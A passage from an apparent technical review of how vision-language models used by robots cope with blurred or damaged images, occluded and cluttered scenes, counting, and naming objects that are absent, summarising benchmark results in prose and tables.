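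Saxena and colleagues suspect that warping does damage because it changes the contents of image patches. An encoder learns what a patch usually contains, such as a piece of an edge or a texture of a certain fineness. Warping moves these pieces around, and interpolation (filling in new pixels between old ones) changes their texture. Noise, compression and changes in brightness leave edges in place. Ordinary blur softens edges without moving them, which would explain why it does less damage than warping.

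Cropping is a simpler possible explanation for the models' failures on enlarged pictures. Saxena and colleagues do not say whether they cropped the enlarged pictures back to their original size. If they did, a picture enlarged six times would keep only one thirty-sixth of its area, and the models would have failed because most of the scene was missing. Shi and colleagues also enlarged pictures but sent every part to the models, and recall rose in most of their tests. The 34-point loss is therefore weak evidence against enlarging a robot's pictures while keeping the whole scene.

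Shrinking a 640-pixel-wide image to 224 pixels reduces it to 35% of its width, the middle level of shrinking in VLM-RobustBench. On MMBench, shrinking was not among the five most harmful changes at that level for any model. It could still harm a robot's ability to read images, because MMBench questions probably seldom depend on anything as small as a ping-pong ball across the room.

### Artificial and real blur

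Software blur differs from the blur of a moving camera in ways that could make these results misleading in either direction:

- The subject of a web photograph usually fills much of the frame, so a 15-pixel streak affects only its outline. The same streak can wipe out a small object on a robot's table.
- Software usually applies the same streak to the whole picture. A robot's streaks vary with distance and position, so some objects stay readable while others vanish.
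- Real blur often comes with grain and poor focus in dim rooms. VLM-RobustBench applies each change separately and cannot show how they combine.
- A sensor adds up light, whereas blur software often averages stored pixel values, which follow a different brightness scale. Bright reflections on metal or plastic leave stronger streaks in a real picture.

The first and third differences suggest that the tests understate the harm to a robot that takes pictures while moving. For a robot that stops before taking a picture, the tests of strong blur overstate the harm. To measure the effect directly, researchers would have to take pairs of pictures of the same table, one with a still camera and one with a moving camera, and count the objects that a VLM names in each.

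### Blur and small models on a robot's own computer

A robot that runs its VLM on board may need a small or compressed model. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, Erol (2026) compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B, compressed by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, with SmolVLM2-500M, which has about a fifteenth as many parameters. When Erol slightly blurred 100 pictures that both models had read correctly, each model got three wrong, a drop in accuracy of 3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0 to 7).

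This result is too uncertain to show how much blur matters. Erol also ran the uncompressed Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same 100 pictures, and it got three wrong before blurring and three after. So switching between two versions of one model changed as many answers as blurring did. The smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B fell from 81% to 77%, which is also only four pictures. The blur was mild. Erol used a Gaussian blur with a spread of 2 pixels but computed it over a 5-by-5-pixel window, which cuts off its edges and leaves an effective spread of about 1.3 pixels.

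Erol's larger tests, on 4,000 ordinary pictures, matter more to an operator. On 2,000 questions about images, the compressed Qwen model gave its answers an average probability of 99.9% but got only 55.6% of them right. An operator could not use that probability to catch misreadings, because right and wrong answers look equally certain. SmolVLM2's confidence varied more, but it was mostly between 37% and 63% on captions, even though Erol scored 92.2% of the captions as correct. That score is generous, because a caption passed if it shared a single content word with a human one.

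Asking the models to check their own answers also worked poorly. For objects the models had correctly named, Erol asked whether it was true that the object was not in the picture. On the caption images, SmolVLM2 agreed every time and Qwen agreed 14% of the time. A robot that uses a small VLM to confirm its own list of objects should therefore avoid negative questions, which can make the model reject an object it had correctly named.

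### Damaged pictures and action policies

In *StableVLA*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested several VLA policies on simulated tasks with blurred or otherwise damaged camera images. VLA-Adapter, a small policy that succeeded in about 96% of attempts on clean images, failed completely under some kinds of damage, such as severe blur. On tasks that test handling of different objects, its success rate was 96.8% on clean images. Averaged over all kinds of damage, that rate fell to 71.0%, 44.1% and 29.3% at severity levels 3, 4 and 5.

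Fu and colleagues trace much of this loss to the network that connects the image encoder to the language model. They added a second path to it that compares the channels of the vectors (the individual numbers in each one) and weakens those that vary independently of the others, on the assumption that these mostly carry noise. They kept the ordinary path to preserve fine detail. This change raised success on the same tasks to 92.4%, 83.6% and 70.2% at the three levels, without extra training data. When a real robot packed a doll using damaged images, the modified policy succeeded in 50% of attempts, compared with 20% for VLA-Adapter and 40% for the larger π0.5.

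Another remedy is to repair the picture before the policy receives it. In *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs* (2026), Guarnizo Orjuela, Scappatura and colleagues trained a network to do this, using pairs of clean and damaged pictures from simulated tasks. The table shows the success rates of two policies with and without it.

| Picture | π0.5 | π0.5, restored | SmolVLA | SmolVLA, restored |
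|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90 | 89 | 43 | 33 |
| Random noise | 87 | 79 | 13 | 4 |
| Water drops on the lens | 68 | 87 | 11 | 15 |
| Black square in the middle | 65 | 89 | 16 | 11 |
| Black lines over 20% of the picture | 62 | 89 | 1 | 15 |
| Black lines over 50% of the picture | 2 | 87 | 0 | 3 |

When lines covered half the picture, restoring the image raised π0.5's success rate from 2% to 87%. The restoration network could rebuild the scene from what remained between the lines, so the policy had failed on pictures that still contained the information it needed. But restoration made π0.5 worse on noisy pictures, which it had handled well, and lowered SmolVLA's success rate on clean ones by ten points. An operator would do better to use restoration only when a picture is visibly damaged.

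Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues trained the network on recordings of the same tasks and kinds of damage that they used for testing, so these gains would probably be smaller in an unfamiliar room. Their tests did not include motion blur. Restoration can also add objects that aren't there, because the network fills in a black square from the scenes it has learned. If it paints a mug where mugs usually stand, the VLM will report one. When the robot has time, it can avoid this risk by taking a second picture from closer up with the camera still, which also records detail that the first one lacked. Someone has to clean the lens if dirt on it is causing the damage.

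## Hidden objects and crowded scenes

Occlusion means that one object hides part or all of another from the camera. Clutter means that many objects lie close together in one view, whether or not they overlap. A mug behind a cereal box on an otherwise empty table is occluded, but the scene is not cluttered. Fifteen small parts laid side by side in a tray are cluttered, even if the camera can see each one fully. A sink full of dishes has both occlusion and clutter.

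Occlusion removes information from the picture, so the robot has to move the camera or the objects to get it back. A cluttered picture without overlap still shows all the objects, so the model may do better if it receives the picture in parts.

Occlusion may reduce accuracy more than clutter does. In the 2017 robot tests, ResNet-50 did much worse on partly hidden objects than on those with close neighbours. But its input was cut-outs of single objects, which removed most of the clutter, so the comparison provides little evidence about a model given an image of the whole table.

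### Noticing that part of an object is hidden

*Beyond the Visible* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) introduced O-Bench, a set of 4,588 multiple-choice questions about partly hidden objects. The researchers started with photographs in which a target object was fully visible. An image generator then drew a second object that suited the scene, and a program pasted it either over part of the target or beside it. Because the researchers had the original photographs, they knew exactly what each pasted object hid. They reviewed about 40,000 of these pictures and kept 1,365.

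The benchmark asks five kinds of question:

- *Pair*: does one named object partly hide another?
- *Hidden or not*: is a named object partly hidden? The question doesn't mention what might be hiding it.
- *Full appearance*: which of four descriptions fits the whole object, including the part out of view?
- *Reasoning*: a question whose answer depends on the hidden part, such as how many tyres a truck has.
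- *Share hidden*: what percentage of the object is out of view? The options are ranges five points wide.

Liu and colleagues tested 22 VLMs and three people, who answered 500 questions each. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of them.

| | Pair | Hidden or not | Full appearance | Reasoning | Share hidden | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50.0 | 50.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 35.0 |
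| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.3 | 45.8 | 46.8 | 26.2 | 27.5 | 42.3 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 72.2 | 51.4 | 60.1 | 41.8 | 30.4 | 51.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.1 | 75.0 | 51.1 | 37.4 | 32.1 | 53.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.5 | 76.7 | 66.3 | 51.1 | 32.5 | 62.2 |
| People | 97.0 | 96.7 | 91.3 | 84.0 | 79.0 | 89.6 |

The second column matters most for a robot. Many models did no better than chance at saying whether something covered part of an object, and they erred toward saying nothing did. When an object was partly hidden, most of the open models said so less than half the time. Models that misjudged how much of an object was hidden usually guessed too low.

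A describer that doesn't mention when objects are partly hidden reports a bottle standing behind a box as simply a bottle. The name is correct, but the proposer then suggests picking it up, and the arm may hit the box. The description also doesn't indicate that a second look would help.

On the full-appearance questions, which involve guessing the hidden part of an object, mean accuracy across the 22 models fell from 57.3% when less than a fifth of the object was hidden to 36.8% when at least two fifths was hidden. Letting three of the models reason at length before answering raised their mean scores by about five points. Larger models did better only up to a point. InternVL3 scored 46.0% with 14 billion parameters, 51.2% with 38 billion and 51.0% with 78 billion.

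O-Bench doesn't measure how often a model misses or misnames a hidden object, because each question names the object. Liu and colleagues also excluded pictures in which the pasted object covered too much of the target for anyone to recognize it, although a robot still has to deal with such views.

### Counting behind a black box

*CAPTURE* (Pothiraj, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could count objects when some were hidden. The researchers used 924 photographs of objects in regular patterns, such as rows of cups or bottle caps, and covered part of each photograph with a black box. The models had to count the objects as if the pattern continued behind the box. The researchers also made 1,250 artificial images of dots and squares.

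The error for each answer was the difference between the true and given numbers, divided by their sum. In one photograph, GPT-4o described 20 bread rolls as a four-by-four grid and answered 16, an error of 4/36, or 11.1%. An answer with no number counted as a 100% error. The table shows the average error in percent, so lower is better.

| Model | Photographs, no box | Photographs, with box | Dots and squares, no box | Dots and squares, with box |
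|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.3 | 14.8 | 5.9 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2-VL | 19.0 | 29.3 | 6.6 | 11.7 |
| Molmo | 25.9 | 32.5 | 8.4 | 17.7 |
| InternVL2 | 26.2 | 32.9 | 16.4 | 17.6 |
| Average | 21.1 | 27.4 | 9.3 | 14.2 |

Covering part of each photograph with a box raised the average error by 6.28 percentage points. Three students had an error of 3.8% on 100 of the covered photographs, so people can do the task.

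Most of the models' error was there even without the box, though. The photographs contained about 61 objects on average, and the models could not count them reliably even when all were visible. If 14 of 61 objects were hidden, a program that counted the visible ones perfectly and ignored the rest would have an error of about 13%, slightly better than GPT-4o's average. Pothiraj and colleagues tested CountGD, a program that counts only visible objects, on 149 of the photographs. When they added the box, its error rose from 3.2% to 10.3%, which was still lower than the error of any of the four VLMs.

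This test rewards models for guessing that a pattern continues where the view is blocked. That guess is sensible for a parking lot, but an egg carton with its lid half closed may have eggs missing. A robot's describer shouldn't guess this way freely, because the proposer needs to know which objects the camera saw and which part of the scene it couldn't see.

Pothiraj and colleagues also cite earlier work in which VLMs were good at classifying single occluded objects. This suggests that the models can often name a half-covered object from its visible features but have trouble when they must reason about the hidden part.

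### Objects held in a hand

A gripper or a human hand covers part of whatever it picks up. *OCC-MLLM-CoT-Alpha* (Wang, Li and Di, 2025) tested whether VLMs could name the object held in a hand in computer-generated pictures. Without extra training, GPT-4V named 3.6% of the objects correctly and GPT-4o 13.1%.

These scores are very low, but the test had no pictures of the same objects without the hand, so it's unclear how much of the failure comes from occlusion. After training on about 10,000 of the pictures, GPT-4o's score rose from 13.1% to 55.3%. The hand also covered the objects in the pictures used to test the trained model, so occlusion can't explain all of the earlier failure. The training probably also taught GPT-4o what the rendered objects looked like and which names the researchers expected.

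Wang and colleagues then built a system that first describes simple features of the object, such as whether it is round, long or thin, and then assesses whether the object is clear enough to identify. If not, it calls a second model to reconstruct the object's full 3D shape before naming it. With about 100,000 training examples, the largest version correctly named 71.0% of the objects, compared with 64.1% for the same VLM trained without these steps. The smallest version improved less, from 61.2% to 63.9%.

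Even after training on pictures of the same kind, the best system got more than a quarter of the objects wrong. An operator who wants a robot to confirm what it has grasped would do better to have it compare pictures from before and after the grasp than rely on the view of the closed gripper.

### Robot policies with a blocked view

In *LIBERO-Occ*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how occlusion affects VLA policies. They took simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark and placed an extra object between the main camera and something the task required. They replayed a recorded solution in each new scene and kept only the scenes where it still worked, so the arm could always complete the task. This gave 2,000 tasks.

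The table gives the percentage of successful attempts when the policies received only the main camera's picture. The last three columns split the occluded tasks by what the extra object hid.

| Policy | Original tasks | Occluded tasks | Object to move hidden | Destination hidden | Both hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniVLA | 88.3 | 57.1 | 47.8 | 81.9 | 28.0 |
| π0 | 89.3 | 49.3 | 40.8 | 70.8 | 25.1 |
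| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.8 | 48.0 | 35.2 | 77.9 | 16.6 |
| OpenVLA | 92.7 | 40.7 | 28.9 | 67.5 | 13.4 |
| π0.5 | 90.0 | 40.6 | 29.8 | 67.9 | 9.7 |

The policies lost between 31 and 52 points. An extra object can disrupt a policy just by changing the picture, even where it hides nothing important. That probably explains only part of the loss, since the policies did much better when the same kind of object hid the destination. Hiding the object to be moved hurt performance more, which makes sense because grasping an object requires a more exact position than releasing it.

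These occlusions were severe. In the part of the benchmark that varies the objects, the middle half of the scenes had 58% to 80% of the target hidden. O-Bench classifies 40% occlusion as heavy.

A wrist camera made up for much of the loss. Adding its picture raised the policies' success by 2 to 8 points on the original tasks and by 22 to 46 points on the occluded tasks. This suggests that a wrist picture would help a model describe a scene most when something blocks the head camera, though Li and colleagues measured successful movements, not how well the policies recognized objects.

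The researchers also trained a policy to generate the wrist picture from the main one. It succeeded in 65.1% of the occluded tasks with the generated picture and in 74.0% with a real one. The generated picture may be good enough for steering an arm, but it would be a poor basis for describing the scene, because it shows what usually stands behind such a box and a VLM would list those objects as if a camera had recorded them.

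### How features of different objects get mixed up

Clutter can cause errors even when every object is in full view. *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (Campbell, Rane and colleagues, 2024) explains this with the binding problem, an idea from psychology. To see a red mug, a person or model has to link the colour red, the mug shape and a location to one object. The same internal resources represent the colours and shapes of all the objects in view, so processing many objects at once can link a feature to the wrong one. For example, a person who glances at a green square and a red circle may report a red square. People avoid this by looking at objects one at a time.

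Campbell and colleagues ran three kinds of test on four models from 2023 and 2024: GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

In the search test, the model had to say whether a target was in the picture, among 4 to 50 other shapes. In the easy version, the target was a green circle among red circles, so the model only had to detect green. All four models scored 100%, however many red circles there were. In the hard version, the target was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, so the model had to find the right combination of colour and shape. Accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell steadily as the researchers added more. The number and size of the objects can't explain the difference, because they were the same in both versions.

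In the counting test, the models gave the right number for most pictures with one to five objects, but accuracy dropped sharply for pictures with six or more. They counted best when each object had its own colour and shape and worst when all the objects were identical.

The third test comes closest to reading a scene. The models had to list every object in pictures of 8 to 15 shapes. Campbell and colleagues counted the feature triplets in each picture, which are sets of three objects where one pair shares one feature and another pair shares a different one. On a kitchen table, a red bowl, a red mug and a blue mug form a triplet, and the typical mistake would be to report a blue bowl. The models made the most errors on pictures with the most triplets.

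Triplets may also explain why accuracy falls so quickly as scenes get more crowded. A table with 5 objects contains 10 sets of three, one with 10 objects contains 120, and one with 15 contains 455. Only some of these are feature triplets, but the chances for a mix-up grow much faster than the number of objects. Saccon and colleagues photographed tables with at most five objects, so the high scores in that study come from scenes with fewer objects than the number at which these models started to fail.

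If the account is right, a table of varied household objects should be easier to read than a shelf of similar bottles that differ only in cap colour or label. Campbell and colleagues tested pictures of simple shapes, not photographs. Newer models may also have a limit much higher than about five objects, since GPT-6.1 found targets in an artificial picture with 324 items as well as it did in emptier ones.

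### Crowded paintings

For *VisualOverload*, Gavrikov, Lin and colleagues (2025) collected 150 museum paintings full of people, animals and objects, most at about 4K resolution. Six people wrote 2,720 questions that need no knowledge of art, such as how many bottles are visible or what colour a certain person's trousers are. Yes/no questions come in opposite pairs, such as "Is it day?" and "Is it night?", and a model has to get both right to score.

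The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the 37 models.

| | Colour of an object | Activity | Counting | Whole scene | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 25.0 | 25.0 | 0.0 | 25.0 | 16.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 43.6 | 35.3 | 13.2 | 43.2 | 30.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.1 | 63.3 | 34.9 | 85.3 | 61.5 |
| InternVL3-38B | 78.5 | 76.7 | 35.4 | 92.2 | 67.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.1 | 76.0 | 41.7 | 92.1 | 68.1 |
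| o3 | 69.8 | 74.0 | 36.7 | 94.7 | 69.5 |

The better models could identify the type of scene but were much less accurate on its details. To answer the colour questions, a model has to find one person among many and report the colour of that person's clothes. This requires linking the colour to the right person, and according to the binding account that link is fragile. InternVL3-38B got about one in five of the colour questions wrong.

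Counting was the weakest skill. Models usually got small numbers right but undercounted large ones. Some refused to answer, which Gavrikov and colleagues recorded as a count of zero. The errors were large, since accepting any answer within 10% of the true number raised average accuracy by only 1.6 points.

The best model, o3, got 19.6% of the hardest questions right. The score is low largely because Gavrikov and colleagues defined a question as hard if at most 20% of the models answered it correctly.

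The test also mixes clutter with other difficulties. The figures in a crowded painting are small, so each gets few image vectors. They are also painted, while VLMs have learned mostly from photographs. Gavrikov and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not apply to natural images.

### Where the count gets lost

A model that miscounts objects may have failed to separate them, or may have separated them but failed to turn the result into a word. In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of Qwen3-VL-32B to try to find out which.

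The model was asked to count the black stones in pictures of six-by-six Go boards, which held up to 20 black stones and a similar number of white ones. It did well up to about five black stones, was close to guessing above eight, and was almost never right by 15. Its accuracy started to fall at about the same number as in the test by Campbell and colleagues.

Pang and colleagues then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the vectors from the image encoder. Each stone was exactly the size of the square that the model turns into one vector. The probe classified each vector by whether it contained a black stone, and a program counted the positives. This count differed from the true number by less than 0.1 stones on average, even on boards where the model's own answer was far off.

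Pang and colleagues repeated this at later stages of the model. The probe was 99.4% accurate on the encoder's output and stayed above 99% through the first 40 layers of the language model, then declined slightly in the last 20 or so. They conclude that the model registers every stone but loses the count when it has to produce a number word.

They found the same pattern in a small model that they trained from scratch. It learned to count up to 99 characters in text, but its training pictures had at most 49 black stones. It counted perfectly up to 49 stones and was never right from 50 onwards, where it often answered 49, 5 or 6. The probe still read the right number from the model's image vectors. For pictures of 50 to 99 stones, the model could also judge with over 70% accuracy whether the number of stones matched the number of characters in a line of text, where guessing would give 50%.

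Alghisi, Roccabruna and colleagues (2025), in *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting*, reached a similar conclusion. They tested seven VLMs on pictures of up to nine coloured shapes and found that accuracy depended on the kind of shape, its position and the presence of other shapes. They examined the layers one by one and traced most of the errors to the output layer, which converts the model's final vectors into words. Retraining only that layer improved accuracy by up to 21% and also helped on real photographs.

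In these results, the encoder does not seem to have mixed anything up. This conflicts with the binding account less than it first appears to, for two reasons.

The Go boards lacked the conditions that would mix several objects in one vector. No stones overlapped, each had its own vector, and only its colour and position mattered. Pang and colleagues note that occlusion and varied objects may add perception errors that their boards could not reveal. On a crowded table, one vector may cover the edge of a mug, part of a spoon and some tablecloth.

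The probe also examined the vectors one at a time, the approach recommended under the binding account, and a program added up the results. The probe's success shows that this procedure can extract the information, but not that the language model can use it when processing all the vectors together.

So both accounts suggest having the model deal with fewer objects at once, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. Splitting pictures into parts raised recall in most of the tests by Shi and colleagues. Labelling objects one at a time made no real difference in tests by Saccon and colleagues, but their tables had little clutter to remove. Molmo, which was trained to point at each object as it counts, still had an average error of 25.9% on the CAPTURE photographs in which nothing was covered.

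Counting tests probably overstate how much crowded scenes harm a robot that chooses its own tasks. A model can suggest picking up a cup whether the table holds six cups or eight. Mixing up objects' features does more harm, because a task such as "put the sponge in the blue bowl" is impossible if the bowl is red.

### Moving things to see what lies beneath

When one object completely covers another, no model can read the answer from the picture. Bhat, Uy and colleagues (2026), in *MG-VQA*, tested whether VLMs would then use a robot arm to find out. They built a simulated table with up to 15 objects, made from scans of real things, and wrote 600 questions of four kinds:

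- *Count*: how many of a certain object are on the table?
- *Find*: is a certain object there? A "yes" counts only if the model also points at it.
- *Beneath*: what lies under a certain object?
- *Compare*: which of three labelled objects is the largest or smallest? At least one label is out of sight at the start.

In the first three kinds, the camera above the table could see at most 10% of the relevant objects. Each of eight models answered the questions three times: with the picture alone, with software that listed and outlined the visible objects, and with that software plus the ability to grasp and push. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the four kinds. The first row shows a fixed strategy that ignores the picture, such as always answering "no" to the find questions.

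| Model | Picture only | With object-listing software | With grasping and pushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No picture | 32.7 | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| GLM 5.3 | 30.2 | 32.5 | 40.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.3 | 34.2 | 41.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 36.5 | 40.7 | 56.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.7 | 40.5 | 64.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42.2 | 40.3 | 69.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 37.0 | 42.5 | 83.0 |
| Average of all eight | 36.2 | 37.6 | 56.8 |

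The scores in the first column are low because Bhat and colleagues deliberately chose questions that the picture could not answer. Without the arm, the models found 7.3% of the objects that were present but hidden. They also got 22.2% of the questions about absent objects wrong, presumably by reporting objects that weren't there. They averaged 42.5% on the find questions, below the 50% they would have scored by always answering "no".

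The arm helped only the models that used it. GPT-6 Astra grasped or pushed objects 3.9 times per question on average, and the other models did so between 0.9 and 2.9 times. On the find questions, Claude Opus 4.8 and four other models typically answered without moving anything.

Models also differed in what they did after a failed grasp. A failed attempt can shift other objects and make the last description of the table out of date. GPT-6 Astra asked for a new description before its next push 98.8% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 did so 4.5% of the time and usually worked from the old one. GLM 5.3 gave up and answered after 46.3% of failed grasps.

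When the prompt reminded Kimi K3 at every step to look under things, its average rose from 56.7% to 66.0%. Claude Opus 4.8 moved more objects when given the same reminder, but its average stayed at 41.5%. Adding a second, slanted camera raised Kimi K3 to 62.3% and Claude Opus 4.8 to 43.7%, and neither model pushed more objects than before. For an operator, adding a camera is safer than adding the reminder, because an arm that pushes through a pile without knowing what is in it can knock a glass off the table.

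Bhat and colleagues then had GPT-6 Astra study the models' behaviour and design 40 harder scenes. The five models they tested scored between 17.5% and 27.5%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 25.0%. These figures are rough because there were only ten questions of each kind. They don't predict performance on an ordinary table, since the scenes were built to defeat such models. The simulated scenes also lacked some of the difficulties of a real kitchen or laboratory bench, such as poor light and sensor noise.

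The models failed on scenes that looked tidy. Small objects lay under flat boxes spaced well apart, and the models treated the gaps as evidence that nothing was hidden. Kimi K3's reasoning included the claim that flat boxes and DVD cases could not hide cubes in any meaningful way. A robot relying on a model that makes this assumption would leave the cubes off its list of objects and have no reason to lift a box.

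## Naming objects that are not there

A model can list an object that isn't there because the scene suggests it. Photographs of kitchen counters often include a sponge, so a model that can't make out what lies beside the sink may report one. A model can also miss a real object because nothing in the scene suggests it, as happened with the cubes under flat boxes.

Under this explanation, the picture gives weak evidence about the object, the object often appears in that kind of room in the training data, and the model is not rewarded for saying it is unsure. Researchers have tested all three parts, but almost always on web images, simulated scenes or text.

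### How expectation fills a gap in the picture

Bayes' rule shows how the first two parts combine. The odds that a sponge is present, given the picture, are

odds(sponge | picture) = odds(sponge | kind of room) × L

L is the probability of the visual evidence if there is a sponge, divided by its probability if there isn't. A value near 1 means the picture gives almost no information about whether there is a sponge. Suppose 60% of kitchen counters in the training data have a sponge and 2% of workbenches do. The table gives the resulting probability of a sponge.

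| Picture | L | Kitchen counter | Workbench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, no sponge | 0.02 | 3% | under 0.1% |
| Too blurred to tell | 1 | 60% | 2% |
| Blurred, something like a sponge | 5 | 88% | 9% |

With the uninformative picture, a model that follows these odds would report a sponge in the kitchen whether or not there is one. With the blurred picture, it would miss a real sponge on the workbench, even though that picture makes one more likely. Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) describe both errors this way in *ORIC*. They divide an image into the region that holds the object and the surrounding context, and argue that the context decides the answer when the region is unclear.

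The way developers score answers can also encourage models to name objects that are not there. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". If a wrong answer instead loses c points, naming an object that is present with probability p earns p − c(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is above c/(1 + c). With a penalty of three points the threshold is 75%, so the model should leave out a sponge that has a 60% chance of being there. A robot's operator may well want such a threshold, but a model trained without a penalty for wrong answers has learned to guess.

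### Objects that usually appear together

POPE's random, popular and adversarial questions use the same photographs and differ only in how plausible the absent objects are, so comparing them is a simple test of whether models report objects because they expect them. *Beyond Language Priors* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy and recall for several models. Half of POPE's questions are about absent objects, so the share of those objects that a model wrongly says are present equals 1 + recall − 2 × accuracy. The table gives this share in percent.

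| Model | Random | Popular | Adversarial | Present objects found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 13B | 21 | 32 | 39 | 79 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 14 | 18 | 35 | 91 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 1 | 3 | 5 | 78 |

All three models reported more absent objects when those objects fitted the scene. LLaVA-1.5's rate more than doubled. Qwen2.5-VL's rate also rose but stayed low, at 5%, and mistakes in POPE's labels could account for part of that. Its caution also led it to miss more than one in five of the objects that were there.

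Li, Ling and colleagues made the conflict between object and scene stronger. They took 25 "yes" and 25 "no" questions from POPE and changed only the object each one asked about, keeping the photograph and the correct answer. For a photograph of a baseball field, they replaced a bat with a vehicle that was also in the picture. For a field with a cow, they replaced a truck with a sheep, neither of which was in the picture. Four models, including GPT-5, had F1 scores of 96% to 100% on the original questions and 58% to 61% on the new ones. Guessing would give about 50%.

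The researchers argue that visual difficulty can't explain the drop, because the photographs were identical. This argument holds for the absent objects but is less convincing for the present ones, since the vehicle on a baseball field may be much smaller than the bat. For the present objects, CLIP's score for how well the picture matches the object's name fell from 23.8 to 20.8. The researchers attribute this to the objects fitting the scene less well, but smaller size could also lower the score.

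The full ORIC benchmark has 2,000 such questions on 1,000 MSCOCO photographs. To choose the present objects, the researchers gave GPT-5 the names of the larger objects in a photograph, but not the photograph itself, and kept the smaller objects that it judged unlikely to be there. To choose the absent objects, they found the most similar other photograph and picked the objects missing from the first photograph whose names CLIP matched best to the second. They checked 300 questions by hand and found errors in 2%.

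Qwen3-VL-8B had the highest F1 in the main results, at 79.6%, and GPT-5 scored 78.6%. GPT-5 answered yes to 42% of the questions. Together with its F1 on the "yes" questions, this implies that it missed about 29% of the unexpected objects that were present and reported about 13% of the expected objects that were absent. The small size of the present objects probably contributed to the misses.

Two object detectors, which draw boxes around named objects and don't write text, scored about 72% on the same questions, so some of the difficulty must lie outside the language model. *ClearSight* (2025) attributes more of the problem to how models combine image and text. It finds that VLMs merge the two mainly in their middle layers and give the image too little attention there, so patterns learned from text have more influence on the answer.

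### Whether worse pictures produce more false objects

If weak evidence leads to hallucination, damaging a picture should make hallucination more common. Xu and colleagues tested this with LLaVA-1.5 on POPE. The table gives the model's average accuracy in percent.

| Change | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 84.2 |
| Random noise added to the picture | 73.9 |
| Picture shrunk to 112 by 112 pixels | 75.1 |
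| Weaker image encoder | 82.2 |
| Stronger image encoder | 86.4 |

Shrinking the images leaves a ninth of the pixels that LLaVA-1.5 normally receives. The 9-point loss in accuracy is direct evidence that resolution affects yes/no answers about objects, but it doesn't show that the model reported more objects that weren't there. Accuracy would also fall if the model answered no whenever it couldn't see an object, and Xu and colleagues count missed objects as hallucinations too. They tested one older model this way.

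They also mapped which parts of the picture most affected LLaVA-1.5's answers. When the model wrongly reported an absent object, its attention was more concentrated than when it correctly answered no. In some cases it was focused on something that looked similar to the absent object. Many of these errors may therefore be misidentifications of real objects, such as mistaking a folded cloth for a sponge because it lies beside a sink.

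Xu and colleagues conclude that errors in seeing, as well as habits learned from text, cause hallucination. To support this, they altered training pictures by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels per pixel, just enough to turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Training LLaVA-1.5 to tell the original pictures from the altered ones raised its average POPE accuracy to 88.1%, while the same training with false captions written by GPT-5.5 raised it to only 84.9%. However, a computer search found the picture alterations, and a robot's camera is unlikely to produce them.

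Results for free descriptions are less consistent. *Hallucinatory Image Tokens* (2025) reports that the number of hallucinated objects gradually fell as noise increased, mainly because the models wrote shorter answers. The hallucination rate can still rise when the number falls. For example, going from two false objects among ten to one among four raises the object-level CHAIR rate from 20% to 25%.

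The model had not reported most of the remaining hallucinated objects when shown the clean picture. It could have named them because they usually appear in similar scenes, or because the noise created shapes that looked like objects.

*HalLoc* (2025) tests a detector that estimates how likely each word in an answer is to be a hallucination. When the researchers added noise over real objects, the estimated likelihood rose gradually. The objects were still in the pictures, so this probably reflects how the detector responds to noise more than how often a model invents things. In *When Relations Break* (2026), noise, blur, pixelation and excess colour each lowered the scores of a newer model, GPT-5.1, on questions about how objects relate to each other, which is a different skill from saying whether an object is there.

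### The pressure to answer

*Exploring Hallucination of Large Multimodal Models in Video Understanding* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes HAVEN, a test with 6,497 questions about videos from YouTube and public collections. For more than 500 of them, the only right answer is "I don't know", because the options conflict with the question or the question conflicts with the video. On those about events, 15 of the 16 models scored between 5% and 26%. GPT-4o-mini scored 62%, although it also graded the answers, which may have helped it. Valley-Eagle-7B, the best model overall, scored 15%. A model's willingness to say it doesn't know therefore seems to be separate from its general accuracy.

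A robot's prompt can also lead a model to name absent objects. If AutoRT asks for five objects and the table holds only three, the model must either list fewer than five or add two that aren't there. If it adds two, its precision can't exceed 60%.

### Objects planted by the request

The name of a missing object can also come from the request. *HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) studied language models that turn a household task into a list of goals for a robot, such as "soap inside washing machine". In the main experiment, the models received no pictures. A simulator gave them an accurate text description of the scene that listed every object and its possible states.

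The researchers changed either the task or the scene in 2,574 prompts:

- They added an object to the task that the scene lacked, without changing the purpose of the task.
- They removed an object from the scene that the task needed.
- They replaced the whole scene with an unrelated one, so that nothing the task needed was there.
- They gave the objects in the scene different names, such as "pail" for "bucket".

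The table shows the percentage of objects in the models' goals that were missing from the scene. These results come from VirtualHome, the harder of the two simulators.

| Model | Unchanged | Object added to task | Needed object removed | Unrelated scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 3.7 | 25.6 | 20.4 | 38.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.5 | 12.8 | 22.8 | 37.6 |
| GPT-4o | 1.0 | 2.9 | 7.6 | 36.8 |
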